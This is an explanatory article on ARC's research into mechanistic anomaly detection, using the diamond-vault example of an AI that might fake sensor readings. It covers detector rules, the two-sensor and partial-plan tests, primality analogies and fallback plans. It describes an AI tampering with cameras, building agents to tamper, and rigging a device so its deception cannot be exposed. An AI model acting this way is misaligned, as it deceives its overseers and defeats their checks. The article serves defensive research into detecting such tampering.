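A trusted set may contain unnoticed tampering, and even if it doesn't, the predictor may give tampering a small probability. In either case, a full explanation of why the diamond appears would include tampering, unlabelled, among many legitimate reasons. Christiano's rule deals with this by assuming that the bad reasons together account for at most a small share ε of the effect.

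Suppose the diamond can appear for several separate reasons, each of which accounts for some share of its appearances on the trusted set. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of those appearances. For a new case, the detector finds the plausibly good set that explains the least of the diamond's appearance, and raises the alarm if that set explains none of it.

Suppose there are five reasons, and only the last is tampering.

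| Reason | Share | ε = 0.5% | ε = 2% | ε = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 30% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 3 | 15% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 4% | Pass | Pass | Alarm |
| 5 (tampering) | 1% | Pass | Alarm | Alarm |

With ε = 2%, a plausibly good set has to account for at least 98% of the effect, so it can leave out only the fifth reason, and the detector flags only cases due to tampering. With ε = 5%, the set can also leave out the fourth reason, so the detector also flags honest cases due to that reason. In 1,000 cases with the same mix of reasons, the detector would raise 50 alarms, 40 of them false. With ε = 0.5%, the set has to include all five reasons, so the detector misses tampering.

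When each case has exactly one reason, the rule flags that reason if its share of the trusted set is no larger than ε. So ε must be at least as large as tampering's share and smaller than the share of any honest reason the owner wants to allow. Such an ε usually exists only if the owner builds the trusted set carefully enough to keep tampering's share very low.

The result also depends on how finely the explanation divides the reasons. If the first reason in the table were split into 50 variants with a share of 1% each, ε = 2% would flag all of them. Christiano's extreme example has a billion equally common reasons and an ε of one in a billion, so an ordinary case looks as suspicious as tampering. The owner could use a smaller ε, or ask the AI for plans that succeed for a mix of reasons closer to the normal mix.

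The rule also needs a limit on which sub-explanations the detector may consider. Christiano says that choosing one has to be like choosing terms from a sum, not like training a classifier that can label individual cases arbitrarily. Suppose the detector could use the sub-explanation "all five reasons, except in this new case". It would account for 100% of the effect on the trusted set, so it would be plausibly good for any ε, but it would explain nothing about the new case. The detector could construct a sub-explanation like this for every new case, so it would flag them all. If the owner instead accepted a case whenever some plausibly good sub-explanation covered it, an unrestricted choice of sub-explanations would let every case through.

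Choosing terms from a sum prevents this because leaving out a reason affects every case that depends on it. To flag an ordinary case that depends on the first reason, the detector would have to leave that reason out and lose half of the effect on the trusted set, far more than ε permits.

In real cases, several reasons may contribute to one forecast, and they may interact. The detector then needs to measure what fraction of the forecast each reason explains, which requires a formal definition of explanation.

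### The search for a definition

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center was trying to build this definition from heuristic arguments, which are estimates that treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them. Christiano also thought causal scrubbing might work. This method tests an explanation of a network by swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the explanation implies this should make no difference.

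In 2025, the centre adopted a more concrete goal, set out in *Competing with sampling*. The usual way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on many random inputs. The centre wants to do at least as well by working from the network's weights, without relying on a sample of its outputs.

Suppose a single unit's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the unit outputs its input if positive and 0 otherwise. A short calculation gives an average output of exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs instead would typically be off by about 0.06, and getting the error down to 0.001 would take more than 300,000 inputs.

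*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) extends this kind of calculation to whole networks with random weights. The method tracks the mean, variance and finer statistics of the activations layer by layer. For wide networks, it is more accurate than sampling with the same amount of computation. But a network with random weights hasn't learned anything about diamonds or cameras. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compares the result to part of the base case of a proof by induction and expects extending it to trained networks to be much harder.

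Even if this approach worked on trained networks, it would only explain why the predictor's forecasts are good on average. To finish the vault's detector, the owner would still need a rule for deciding whether a particular forecast had the same explanation. According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), nobody has yet turned that idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. The centre has mostly set the idea aside while it works on explaining average behaviour. It also lacks a clear definition of "mechanistic", but its working rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

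In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano, who returned to lead the centre in 2026, describes its programme as two bets. The first is that everything a network does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than training the network, and he gives that less than a 50% chance.

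## Telling tampering from an honest but unfamiliar success

Even if the owner could explain every forecast the predictor makes, a detector that looks for unusual reasons for a good image would reject a new and effective defence of the diamond along with the fakes, because both are unusual.

### Three ways to get a good image

In the Alignment Research Center's diagram, the diamond can appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because a defence stops the thief, or because someone fakes the sensors. Christiano thinks a detector could probably tell a stopped theft from faked sensors. But if the trusted set contains only nights when no thief came, the detector may flag the defence too, as it flagged the lock in the previous section.

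David Matolcsi gives a more exotic example in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025). A robber sends a swarm of nanobots to carry off the diamond. The vault's AI builds its own swarm and shoots down the robber's, and the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. The camera shows a diamond because there is one, but nothing like this happened in the trusted set. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that anyone could draw a boundary that counts the nanobot battle as a usual reason for the camera to show a diamond and sensor tampering as an unusual one.

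Matolcsi and his colleagues agreed that events like this would probably cause false alarms, but disagreed about how strange an event had to be. Matolcsi expected an alarm whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill, while others thought it would take something more outlandish. He doubts the disagreement means much while nobody has a working algorithm.

An ordinary test can make a detector look good even if it can't tell tampering from an honest but unfamiliar success. Suppose that out of 1,000 plans with good images, 900 succeed for familiar reasons, 90 succeed honestly for unfamiliar reasons, and 10 involve tampering. A detector that gives the first group a low score and the other two the same high score has an AUROC of about 0.95 and catches all 10 cases of tampering, but 90 of its 100 alarms are false.

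An owner with time to investigate every alarm might accept this. Mark Xu, one of Christiano's co-authors on the original vault report, described such a procedure in an interview with Filan (2023). The owner flags every mechanism missing from the trusted set, inspects it, and adds it to an approved list if it is harmless. If new cases come from the same distribution as a million trusted ones, Xu expects a false alarm rate of around one in a million, because any mechanism much more common than that would already have appeared in the trusted set.

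That is about right for any single reason, but rare reasons add up. Suppose there are 10,000 different honest reasons, each with a probability of one in a million. Together they account for 1% of cases, and on average about 37% of the reasons will be missing from the trusted set. The false alarm rate is then about 1 in 270. The vault's owner is even worse off, because thieves change their methods and the owner can't settle an alarm by inspecting a plan too complicated to follow.

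### Finding where two sensors' histories meet

Xu wants the diamond to appear on camera for the normal reason, but it can be present for any reason. The detector should therefore check how the diamond's presence leads to the image and ignore how the plan kept the diamond there.

With one camera, the owner cannot tell tampering from an honest but unfamiliar success. On a normal night, no thief comes, so the diamond stays on its pedestal and light from it reaches the lens. All three are true in every trusted case, so "the normal reason for the image" could refer to any of them.

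Suppose the owner also puts a pressure plate under the diamond. When the diamond is safe, whether because nobody came or because a defence worked, its safety affects both the camera and the plate. A thief who fakes the readings has to tamper with each sensor separately. The owner can therefore try to define "the diamond is safe" as the shared cause of the two sensors' readings.

The sensors agree more often than they would by chance, which is evidence that their readings have a common cause. In Xu's example, the diamond is present in half the training cases, so each sensor shows it 50% of the time. If the sensors were independent, they would both show it at once 25% of the time, but they actually do so 50% of the time because the same diamond sets off both.

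Christiano's proposal turns this into a test, using the ε rule from the previous section with one added condition:

1. Explain why the two sensors so often show a diamond together on the trusted set.
2. Consider every sub-explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of this effect.
3. For a new plan, keep only the sub-explanations that also account for the camera's reading and for the plate's reading, each taken separately.
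4. Among these, find the one that explains the least of the fact that both sensors show a diamond. If it explains none of it, raise the alarm.

Step 3 is the added condition. Because of it, the detector has to keep the link from "a clever defence works" to "the diamond is safe", since it couldn't explain either reading without that link. If step 3 were missing, the detector could leave the link out, because the trusted set never needed it, and the nanobot defence would set off the alarm.

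Some algebra shows why a fake doesn't get the same protection. Let *D* be 1 if the diamond is safe and 0 if it is gone. Let *C* be 1 if the diamond is gone but something makes the camera show it anyway, and let *W* be the same for the plate, which measures weight. Then

camera = *D* + *C*

plate = *D* + *W*

both = camera × plate = *D* + *C* × *W*.

The other products are always 0 because *C* and *W* are 0 whenever the diamond is safe. Suppose that when the diamond is gone, each sensor wrongly shows it 1% of the time, independently of the other. Both sensors are then wrong in 0.01% of those cases. If the diamond is there half the time, *D* accounts for 99.99% of the cases in which both sensors show it. With ε = 0.1%, a sub-explanation may leave out *C* × *W* but not *D*.

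| | Successful defence | Tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the camera | *D* | *C* |
| Explains the plate | *D* | *W* |
| Explains both together | *D* | *C* × *W* |
| Can the detector leave that term out? | No | Yes |
| Result | Pass | Alarm |

In the tampered case, the detector has a sub-explanation that covers the camera's reading and the plate's reading separately, but not the two together. Xu admitted to Filan that this sounds absurd, since two true statements make a true conjunction. It makes sense only if an explanation is a collection of terms like these, and the detector doesn't have to include every logical consequence of the terms it keeps.

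The proposal also needs the predictor to represent *D* as a single quantity. Suppose the predictor computes each reading directly from *N* (nobody came) and *S* (a defence stopped the thief). Multiplying the readings then gives a term *S* × *S*, which the detector never needs to account for a trusted set of quiet nights. The detector could drop that term as freely as *C* × *W*, and would then flag the honest defence. So the proposal could work on a predictor like the earlier three-bit network that had a unit for the diamond, but not on one like its twin without that unit.

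Xu gives a small example of using the test to search for a plan. A robber is coming, which never happened in training, and a plan can flick any of five levers at a dollar each. The first three together build a wall that stops the robber. The fourth turns on one sensor, and the fifth turns on the other. The cheapest way to get two good readings is to spend two dollars on the last two levers. A detector that flags every new reason for good readings would reject this plan but also the wall, leaving the owner with no way to save the diamond. The two-sensor test rejects only the tampering plan, so the search picks the three-dollar wall.

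### When the fake has a common cause too

Filan objected that tampering also has a common cause, because the AI wanted both sensors to show a diamond. If the AI is good at getting what it wants, that one fact is enough to predict both readings. Xu replied that the explanation must describe how the AI did it, which still involves interfering separately with the camera and the plate. He called this part of the theory confusing, and said the problem is simpler for a system that only predicts than for one that chooses actions.

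A counterfeit diamond is harder to deal with. If it looks and weighs the same as the real one, a single object on the pedestal still triggers both sensors. The two readings then have a common cause, which is that something on the pedestal looks and weighs like the diamond, and this is true of the counterfeit. The owner would need another regularity that the swap breaks, such as the same object staying in place from one moment to the next. Christiano chose two sensors as the simplest case and expects real applications to use a much richer set of relationships.

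Honest improvements to the sensors may also cause problems. Filan asked about an AI that makes the cameras more reliable or keeps the people watching them healthy and alert, since either would change how the readings relate to each other. Xu's fallback is to let people make such changes themselves, slowly. If they add a sixth camera to five old ones, the detector ignores the new one until they have collected a new trusted set, using the old cameras to check the labels. This fails if someone replaces all the cameras at once, because nobody can then check the new ones against the old.

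### Taking away part of the plan

Matolcsi describes a later proposal that he thinks grew out of the two-sensor one. It relies on tampering being fragile. If a deception is only partly carried out, one camera may show a diamond while another shows an empty pedestal, whereas a partly carried out defence may lose the diamond, but working cameras will all show that it is gone.

The owner gives the predictor the starting situation and only some of the plan's steps, and has it predict what the cameras would show. If any selection of steps produces contradictory images, the owner rejects the plan. The owner can run this check without carrying out the plan.

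Suppose a thief is on the way and two cameras watch the pedestal. The honest plan closes the vault door and then bolts it, and it takes both steps to stop the thief. The deceptive plan puts a fake picture in front of each camera.

| Steps kept | Honest plan: camera 1, camera 2 | Deceptive plan: camera 1, camera 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Empty, empty | Empty, empty |
| First only | Empty, empty | **Diamond, empty** |
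| Second only | Empty, empty | **Empty, diamond** |
| Both | Diamond, diamond | Diamond, diamond |

The honest plan and the tampering plan produce the same images when the owner keeps every step or removes every step, so the owner can distinguish them only by removing some of the steps. The honest plan never produces a contradiction between the cameras because neither of its steps touches a camera, so both cameras show what is on the pedestal whichever steps the owner removes.

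This test doesn't contradict the proof about perfect tampering, because it uses the plan as well as the images. The test relies on the predictor to compute the consequences of partial plans that nobody will carry out.

### How many subsets to check

One of Matolcsi's objections is that a plan with *n* steps has 2ⁿ subsets. With 40 steps, that is about 1.1 trillion forecasts. He isn't very worried, because he expects some efficient search to work.

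In simple cases, it is easy to find a shortened plan for which the two cameras disagree. Both cameras show a diamond under the complete plan. Suppose we remove its steps one at a time, in any order, and forecast what the cameras would show after each removal. If the thief would succeed against an idle vault, both cameras show an empty pedestal once no steps are left. Each camera must have changed from "diamond" to "empty" at some point, so unless both changed at the same removal, they disagreed at some stage. For a 40-step plan, this search takes only about 40 forecasts.

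When the plan is an honest defence, removing one step can change both cameras' images. If the door is left unbolted, for example, the diamond is lost and both cameras record the loss. The fragility test therefore detects whether the two good images depend on something in common, as the two-sensor test does. A deception can escape detection if both fakes depend on the same step.

### Tampering that doesn't come apart

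The plan might involve hiring people to fake the cameras, or building another AI to do it. Both cameras show a diamond if the plan includes the hiring step and an empty pedestal if it doesn't. The owner would see the same pattern if the people hired were honest guards.

As Matolcsi understands it, the centre's reply is to delete parts of the explanation instead of parts of the plan. The explanation would include "the hired people will fake camera 1" and "the hired people will fake camera 2", and removing just one of these would expose the contradiction.

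This works only if the explanation contains such details. In a companion post, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), Matolcsi notes that people often explain events by somebody's goals. He expects a shop to have food because competent staff have the job of stocking it, though he doesn't know where they buy the food. A predictor might similarly forecast a diamond on camera because competent people have the job of making sure the camera shows one. That explanation fits equally well whether those people guard the diamond or fake the footage, and it has no separate part for each camera. The centre's usual answer was that an explanation needs to contain only as much as the AI knows, but Matolcsi never understood how to make that precise.

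Christiano's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* (2021) describes another way tampering can be all-or-nothing. It discusses an earlier version of the idea, in which the owner looks for plans that begin like a successful deception but end in an obvious one. In his counterexample, an AI first installs a device that cuts the AI's power unless its next 50,000 actions match a code chosen in advance. Changing any of those actions shuts the AI down before it can tamper with anything, so no nearby plan results in partial tampering.

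Removing the device along with one of the fakes would expose this particular plan, so an owner who tried several orders of removal might catch it. Christiano's more realistic case has no device to remove. In a chaotic environment, an early action may affect which later actions are possible, so all the steps of a deception have to fit together. He argues that such plans could exist, but not that they are likely. If they do exist, they will remain after a search rejects every deception whose steps can be separated.

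### A robber who attacks the cameras

The fragility test can also reject honest plans. Suppose the robber intends to steal the diamond and fake both cameras, and the vault's plan protects all three. To test the plan, the owner removes the steps that protect the diamond and camera 2. The robber takes the diamond and fakes camera 2, while camera 1 still works and shows an empty pedestal. The images contradict each other, so the owner rejects a plan that would have kept the diamond safe and both cameras accurate.

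The centre acknowledged this weakness and had no solution when Matolcsi wrote. The two-sensor proposal may work better, because it involves examining only the complete plan, under which the robber's fakes never reach the cameras.

### The missing link to explanations

Matolcsi's broadest complaint is that the fragility idea has little to do with the rest of the centre's programme. If plans were in English, the owner could delete sentences and see what the predictor then forecast, without any theory of explanation. Even if plans were in a language that only the AI understands, researchers could try crude deletions, or add noise to the AI's activations and look for signs of deception. Matolcsi thinks such experiments are very promising but doesn't see why they need the centre's mathematics.

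Formal explanations are supposed to give a principled way to choose what to delete. But the explanation for an honest success also includes facts such as the constancy of gravity, and Matolcsi has no idea whether the cameras would still agree if someone deleted that fact. He says he may have misunderstood the proposal, and that a version based on deleting parts of explanations might make sense.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) recommends his posts to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. In a 2025 comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, an ARC researcher listed false alarms in mechanistic anomaly detection among the objections that worried them most. In a 2026 reply, Christiano agreed that if an AI builds another AI to do its job, neither the owner nor the first AI can be sure that the new one is aligned. ARC would offer the first AI the same techniques it offers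 human researchers, but doesn't promise that every later system will be safe.

Neither remedy has become a working detector. By 2022, Christiano had mostly set aside the two-sensor proposal until the Alignment Research Center knew more about how its explanations would work. In the centre's 2026 overview, the researcher Mike Winer lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the programme, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic about it. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano writes that he still believes explanations will help developers train AI on the causes of what they observe, but he expects the main bottleneck to be finding explanations at all. When a reader of that post asked how the centre would ensure its methods preserved the intended meaning, he replied that he had some thoughts about why defining a diamond by the regularities it causes should work, but they were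 "far from a complete story".

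## Checking the assumptions about the predictor

Every detector that reads the predictor's internals relies on claims about the predictor that might be false. There are six main ones:

1. The predictor forecasts tampered readings correctly because it models what causes them.
2. Honest and tampered forecasts arise by different mechanisms.
3. An efficient procedure can tell those mechanisms apart.
4. The trusted set contains almost no tampering.
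5. A signal found on easy trusted cases keeps its meaning on hard ones.
6. Nothing has shaped the predictor to hide the signal.

Not every detector needs all six. A probe trained on staged tampering, for example, needs correct labels but not a trusted set free of tampering.

### Forecasts that model their cause

Erik Jenner believes the first assumption because he expects a good predictor to also be right about fakes that go wrong. Suppose a plan puts a screen in front of the camera but leaves a gap at one edge, so the real background shows through. A predictor that forecasts this image correctly probably represents the screen somewhere, because a memorised rule such as "this plan ends with a diamond on camera" wouldn't give the position of the gap. A tester can stage badly placed screens, move each one a few centimetres and check that the edge moves correctly in the forecast.

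A model can make excellent forecasts without modelling what causes the events it predicts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict the paths of planets, even in solar systems it had never encountered. They then fine-tuned it on a small set of gravitational forces to test whether its predictions of other forces would follow Newton's law. The predicted forces instead implied a nonsensical law of gravity, and a different one for each subset of the data.

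Their result for the board game Othello is more worrying for the vault. Networks trained on sequences of moves tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, not by where the pieces were. An honest case and a perfectly tampered one are also different states with the same next observation, so a predictor that grouped states the same way would merge the two cases the owner needs to separate.

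The test that Vafa and colleagues used could be adapted to check whether the predictor separates honest cases from convincing fakes. A tester stages some of each, then tosses a coin for each group to label it 0 or 1. The tester fine-tunes the predictor on a few labelled cases, records its answers on the rest, and repeats the process from the original predictor with new coin tosses. The groups get different labels in about half of the rounds, so if the predictor separates them, its answers for them should differ about as often. If it merges them, its answers will almost never differ.

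An ordinary probe is less informative here because, as Vafa and colleagues point out, several descriptions of the world may be readable from a network's activations, and a probe can't show which of them the network uses. A tamper detector could work with a description that the predictor doesn't use, but then there would have been no training pressure to keep that description accurate.

### Two mechanisms or one

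A predictor might model the screen perfectly and still process honest and tampered plans in the same way. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* (Christiano, December 2022) gives the main reason to expect a difference. The predictor forecasts readings that fit together in ordinary cases because they all reflect one real room, and in tampered cases because somebody designed them to fit together. These look like different mechanisms, but Christiano had no formal definition of "different" and wasn't sure that the difference would be enough to rule out tampering.

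An experiment by Keenan and colleagues offers some support. They applied their test of small weight changes to an image classifier with a backdoor, and images containing the backdoor's trigger formed one cluster, separate from clean images, unfamiliar images and images that an attacker had subtly altered. This result may not carry over to the vault, because a trigger such as a checkerboard pattern has nothing to do with recognising ordinary images, whereas one general model of light and objects might produce all of the vault's forecasts.

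A tester could look for separate mechanisms by changing one thing at a time. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) distinguishes a change in a quantity itself, which can affect everything that depends on it, from a change in only its recorded value, which affects nothing else. A theft changes the quantity itself, while a faked image changes only the recorded value.

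The tester could therefore give the predictor one plan that puts up a screen without touching the diamond, and another that removes the diamond without touching the camera. If the predictor handles the diamond and the camera separately, removing the diamond should change activations related to its weight and shadow, and putting up the screen should not. In the earlier three-bit network without a unit for the diamond, both plans would change the same sum.

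### A number that passes for prime

Two mechanisms can differ without anyone having a practical way to tell which one produced a given output. Christiano's best example comes from tests for prime numbers.

Trying every divisor of a number with hundreds of digits would take far too long. Fermat's test is much faster. To test a number *n*, we choose a smaller whole number *a* (the base), raise it to the power *n*, divide the result by *n* and keep the remainder. If *n* is prime, the remainder is always *a*. For example, 2¹⁵ is 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 15, not 2, so 15 isn't prime.

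The number 561 is 3 × 11 × 17, so it isn't prime either, but it passes Fermat's test for every base *a*. If a prime *p* doesn't divide *a*, then *a*ᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. For the three prime factors of 561, *p* − 1 is 2, 10 and 16, and 560 is a multiple of all three. So if *p* is one of these factors and doesn't divide *a*, then *a*⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*, and *a*⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as *a*. If *p* does divide *a*, both leave a remainder of 0. The difference between *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* is therefore divisible by 3, 11 and 17, and so by 561.

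Mathematicians call numbers like this Carmichael numbers. There are only 43 below a million, compared with 78,498 primes. Someone who tried numbers at random and found that some always passed could easily invent the idea of a prime to explain this, and never find an exception.

| Testing numbers | Protecting the diamond |
|---|---|
| A number | A plan |
| It passes Fermat's test for every base | The forecast images show a diamond |
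| It is prime | The diamond is there |
| It is a Carmichael number | The diamond is gone and the images are fake |
| A test that separates primes from Carmichael numbers | A tamper detector |

The exceptions start to matter when someone searches for a number that passes and also has some other property. If that property is rare among primes and common among other numbers, the search may well end with a Carmichael number. For an extreme example, suppose someone searches upwards from 12 for a multiple of 11 that passes. No prime above 11 is a multiple of 11, so the first number they find is 561. The vault's search also has a second requirement, because the plan must produce a good image reliably, and fakes may be more reliable than defences.

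### The stronger test

Fortunately, there are fast tests that catch Carmichael numbers. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that if *n* is prime, only two remainders give 1 when squared, namely 1 and *n* − 1. To test 561 with base 2, start with 2⁵⁶⁰, which leaves a remainder of 1, and keep halving the exponent:

| Power of 2 | Remainder when divided by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |

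So 67² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561 (67² is 4,489, or 8 × 561 + 1), although 67 is neither 1 nor 560. This would be impossible if 561 were prime. The result also gives the factors of 561, because 67² − 1 is 66 × 68, and 66 shares the factor 33 with 561 while 68 shares the factor 17. All but 10 of the bases from 1 to 560 show that 561 is composite, either in this way or by failing to give 1 at the start.

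Another test, a randomised form of AKS, uses algebra. If *n* is prime, expanding (*a* + *X*)ⁿ and reducing every coefficient to its remainder on division by *n* leaves only *a* + *X*ⁿ. With *n* = 561 and *a* = 1, a term 187*X*³ is left over. A large *n* gives too many terms to write out, but the calculation is quick if we treat *X*ʳ as 1 for some small *r*, and a number that isn't prime will still probably fail.

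### Having only the first test

Suppose people knew Fermat's test and could not find a better one. The number 561 would keep passing as they tried new bases. A network trained to predict whether numbers pass might learn Fermat's test, and its predictions would then be perfect for both primes and Carmichael numbers.

The usual way to calculate 2⁵⁶¹ is by repeated squaring, which goes through 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰, so the remainders 67 and 1 appear among the intermediate results of Fermat's test. A detector reading those results could raise the alarm whenever squaring a number other than 1 or *n* − 1 gives 1. But its designer would have to think of checking for this, because when the number being tested has hundreds of digits, the intermediate results before the 1 look like random digits whether or not the number is prime.

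The assumption can fail because no efficient test exists, or because one exists that neither training nor researchers can find. Mathematicians were in the second situation until the 1970s, when, according to ARC, they first learned how to extend Fermat's test to catch Carmichael numbers. There is no obvious automatic way to turn Fermat's test into either of the stronger tests, which are also more complicated and so might be harder for a network to learn.

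Christiano would like a recipe that describes the stronger test by referring to parts of the weaker one, perhaps with an instruction to randomise them. If the recipe were shorter than the original test, finding it might be no harder than finding the original. He thought this plausible for the AKS primality test, although an automatic method would have to make a basic discovery about primes without using any facts about numbers.

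If the vault's predictor passed only the first test, it could forecast that the camera would show a diamond, but it would have no usable distinction between a real diamond and a fake image. The search could still try plans until one scored well. The system would then tamper competently without, in some sense, knowing that it was tampering, and it couldn't give an honest answer about the diamond even if it tried.

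### The 20% estimate

In December 2022, Christiano put the chance at about 20% that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and enough to rule out sensor tampering. That was high enough to make relying on this claim the centre's preferred plan until somebody ruled it out.

His best evidence in favour was that he knew of no counterexample, meaning a function with two clearly distinct reasons for the same output and no known efficient way to tell them apart. When a function has two such reasons, there tends to be an efficient test that separates them. For example, the determinant of a table of numbers with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) is *ad* − *bc*. It is zero for the rows (1, 2) and (2, 4) because the two products cancel, and zero for (0, 2) and (0, 5) because both products contain a zero. We can find out which reason applies by replacing every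 nonzero entry with a random number and recalculating. The determinant will almost certainly no longer be zero in the first case, but it will still be zero in the second.

Christiano didn't think this evidence was strong. A claim about every possible circuit would have consequences all over mathematics, so it would be surprising if it were true. Counterexamples are also hard to look for while nobody can say precisely what makes two mechanisms distinct.

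Christiano was more hopeful about the practical task. ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, from the same month, divides the plan into defining an explanation, finding explanations for important behaviours, and checking whether a particular case has a given explanation. He had some intuition that the definition and the check should be possible, and he expected significant progress on both within six months. He saw finding the explanations as the main technical risk.

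The centre has also tried to state precisely its belief that surprising behaviour always has an explanation. Its 2025 paper *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposes a conjecture about reversible circuits, which never turn two different inputs into the same output. The conjecture concerns circuits that turn 3*n* bits into 3*n* bits, where no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros. This would be an extraordinary coincidence in a circuit that behaved randomly. With *n* = 5, 1,024 inputs end in five zeros, and each has a 1 in 32 chance of giving an output that also ends in five zeros, so the chance that none does is about one in 100 trillion.

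The conjecture is that a single efficient program can check an explanation for every such coincidence. Under the conjecture, every circuit with the property has a reasonably short hint that makes the program accept it, while for 99% of random circuits no hint works. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes random neural networks as another setting for the conjecture.

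If the conjecture is false, the centre may lose faith that neural networks are explainable and change direction. Even if it is true, the detector still needs a way to decide which of two explanations applies to a given plan, and a hint for the circuit as a whole doesn't provide one.

In 2025 the centre expected to accept some facts about a network's computation without explaining them, such as the fact that a chess program values a queen at nine pawns. In a comment on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, Christiano calls this scary in retrospect, because "the model tells the truth" might have been accepted as another such fact. By 2026 the centre aimed to explain everything in a purely computational system, which he considers bolder and easier to prove wrong.

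In *Returning to ARC* in August 2026, Christiano gave the centre about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained networks automatically and use them to predict behaviour, so the 10% isn't a revision of the 20%. He added in the discussion that the centre can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

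### What else would fail

If no efficient test for tampering exists, anomaly detection fails, and so do most other ways of getting the truth out of the predictor.

Even a perfect scoring rule, under which an honest reporter always beats a human simulator, may not be enough to train a model to answer questions honestly. Training would still have to find an honest reporter that can work out the answer in a reasonable time. If there isn't one, the reward makes no difference, just as a prize for recognising primes quickly wouldn't help if no fast test for primes existed.

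Interpretability has the same problem. Researchers might understand every step of the predictor's calculation, as a mathematician understands every step of Fermat's test, and still be unable to tell whether a plan looks good because of tampering. But if an efficient test for tampering existed and training had merely failed to find it, studying the calculation might lead them to the test.

ARC extends the argument to debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a human judge. If the best plans come from an opaque predictor whose mechanisms nobody can distinguish, the debaters can't distinguish them either. Debate might fail more safely, by producing a weaker system instead of one that tampers, but this helps little if other developers go ahead with the stronger system.

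All of this concerns the worst case. Christiano thinks that even if some mechanisms are indistinguishable, developers may be able to manage the problem for a long time, possibly with systems well beyond human ability.

### Christiano's fallbacks

He suggests three ways to proceed without a general method for telling mechanisms apart. The most direct is to secure the sensors until tampering with them is harder than protecting the diamond. People could install redundant sensors and use other AI systems to search the sensors for weaknesses.

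The overseer only has to decide whether a record of actions and readings might be the result of tampering, which doesn't require a sensor that always reveals the truth. The overseer can also reject a plan over anything odd that an honest plan could have avoided. Many of the more frightening plans involve building another agent to do the tampering, and the overseer can watch for that.

Christiano has two objections to relying on this. First, a sensor reading ends up as an entry in a dataset on a computer, so anyone who seizes the computer can rewrite the reading, however good the sensor was. Second, if the most capable AI systems would tamper whenever they could, safety would depend on the defenders staying physically stronger, which he thinks is unstable.

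The next fallback requires less of the sensors, only that they be good enough that nobody defeats them by accident. Any plan that succeeds in tampering must then come from a process that was trying to tamper, so the owner examines the process that proposes plans instead of the predictor.

Prime numbers show why this might work. Among the numbers below a million that pass Fermat's test for every base, only about one in 1,800 is a Carmichael number, so a program that tries numbers at random will rarely find one. A program built to produce Carmichael numbers might multiply suitable primes together, such as 7 × 13 × 19 = 1,729. But this program has the factors in its memory, so an inspector who reads the memory can tell that 1,729 isn't prime without a better test.

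The weak point is that the proposer, like the predictor, might not distinguish tampering from honest success, and could still find plans that succeed. Christiano sees this as the main obstacle, though he couldn't easily adapt the primality example to show it. Building an agent that wants to tamper is also a simple plan for tampering with any sensor. He replies that the new agent would still have to tamper deliberately, so its computation may provide the evidence.

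His last suggestion is to check that the AI knows what is going on. Developers would define "knowledge" precisely, design a detector that catches any tampering the AI knows about, and verify that the AI understands its situation well enough for the detector to apply. For instance, they might keep measuring how hard it is for the AI to answer questions about the room, and stop if it became much harder. The coin-toss test on staged fakes would be another such check.

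There is a reason to take this seriously, though Christiano calls it a vague catch-all. Primality may be unusual in having so little internal structure. A predictor that models a room mechanically would have to represent where the diamond is, what it weighs and what it blocks from view. It is hard to imagine all of that working while the difference between a diamond and a picture of one stays hidden. However, nobody has a definition of knowledge good enough to turn this into an argument.

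### Trusted cases and hard cases

The remaining assumptions are about the data and the training. People have reason to believe the trusted set contains no tampering if they wrote the plans themselves or watched the vault closely while it carried them out. If some gets in anyway, the detector will treat it as normal.

An audit can limit how much tampering the trusted cases are likely to contain. If 0.1% of them involved tampering, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. Finding none is therefore good evidence that the share is below 0.1%, provided the auditors recognise tampering when they see it. If they recognise only half of it, they need a sample of 6,000, and if they can't recognise any of it, no sample is large enough. A smaller trusted set is easier to audit thoroughly, and the method of Keenan and colleagues needs only a small one. However,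 a smaller set also omits more of the ways to succeed without tampering.

Even a perfectly clean set contains only cases that people could check, but the owner wants to use the detector on plans that people can't check. The owner hopes that the predictor represents the diamond in the same way for both. The orbit experiment suggests that it may not, since that network's implied law of gravity changed from one part of the data to another.

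The labels don't settle the matter either. *MAD Agenda*, by awestover, gives an example in which a language model writes that a character screams, sometimes because the character is scared and sometimes because they are excited. If every scream in the training stories comes from fear, a probe that learns to recognise those screams may also respond to screams of excitement. The earlier diamond probe could fail on a fake screen for the same reason.

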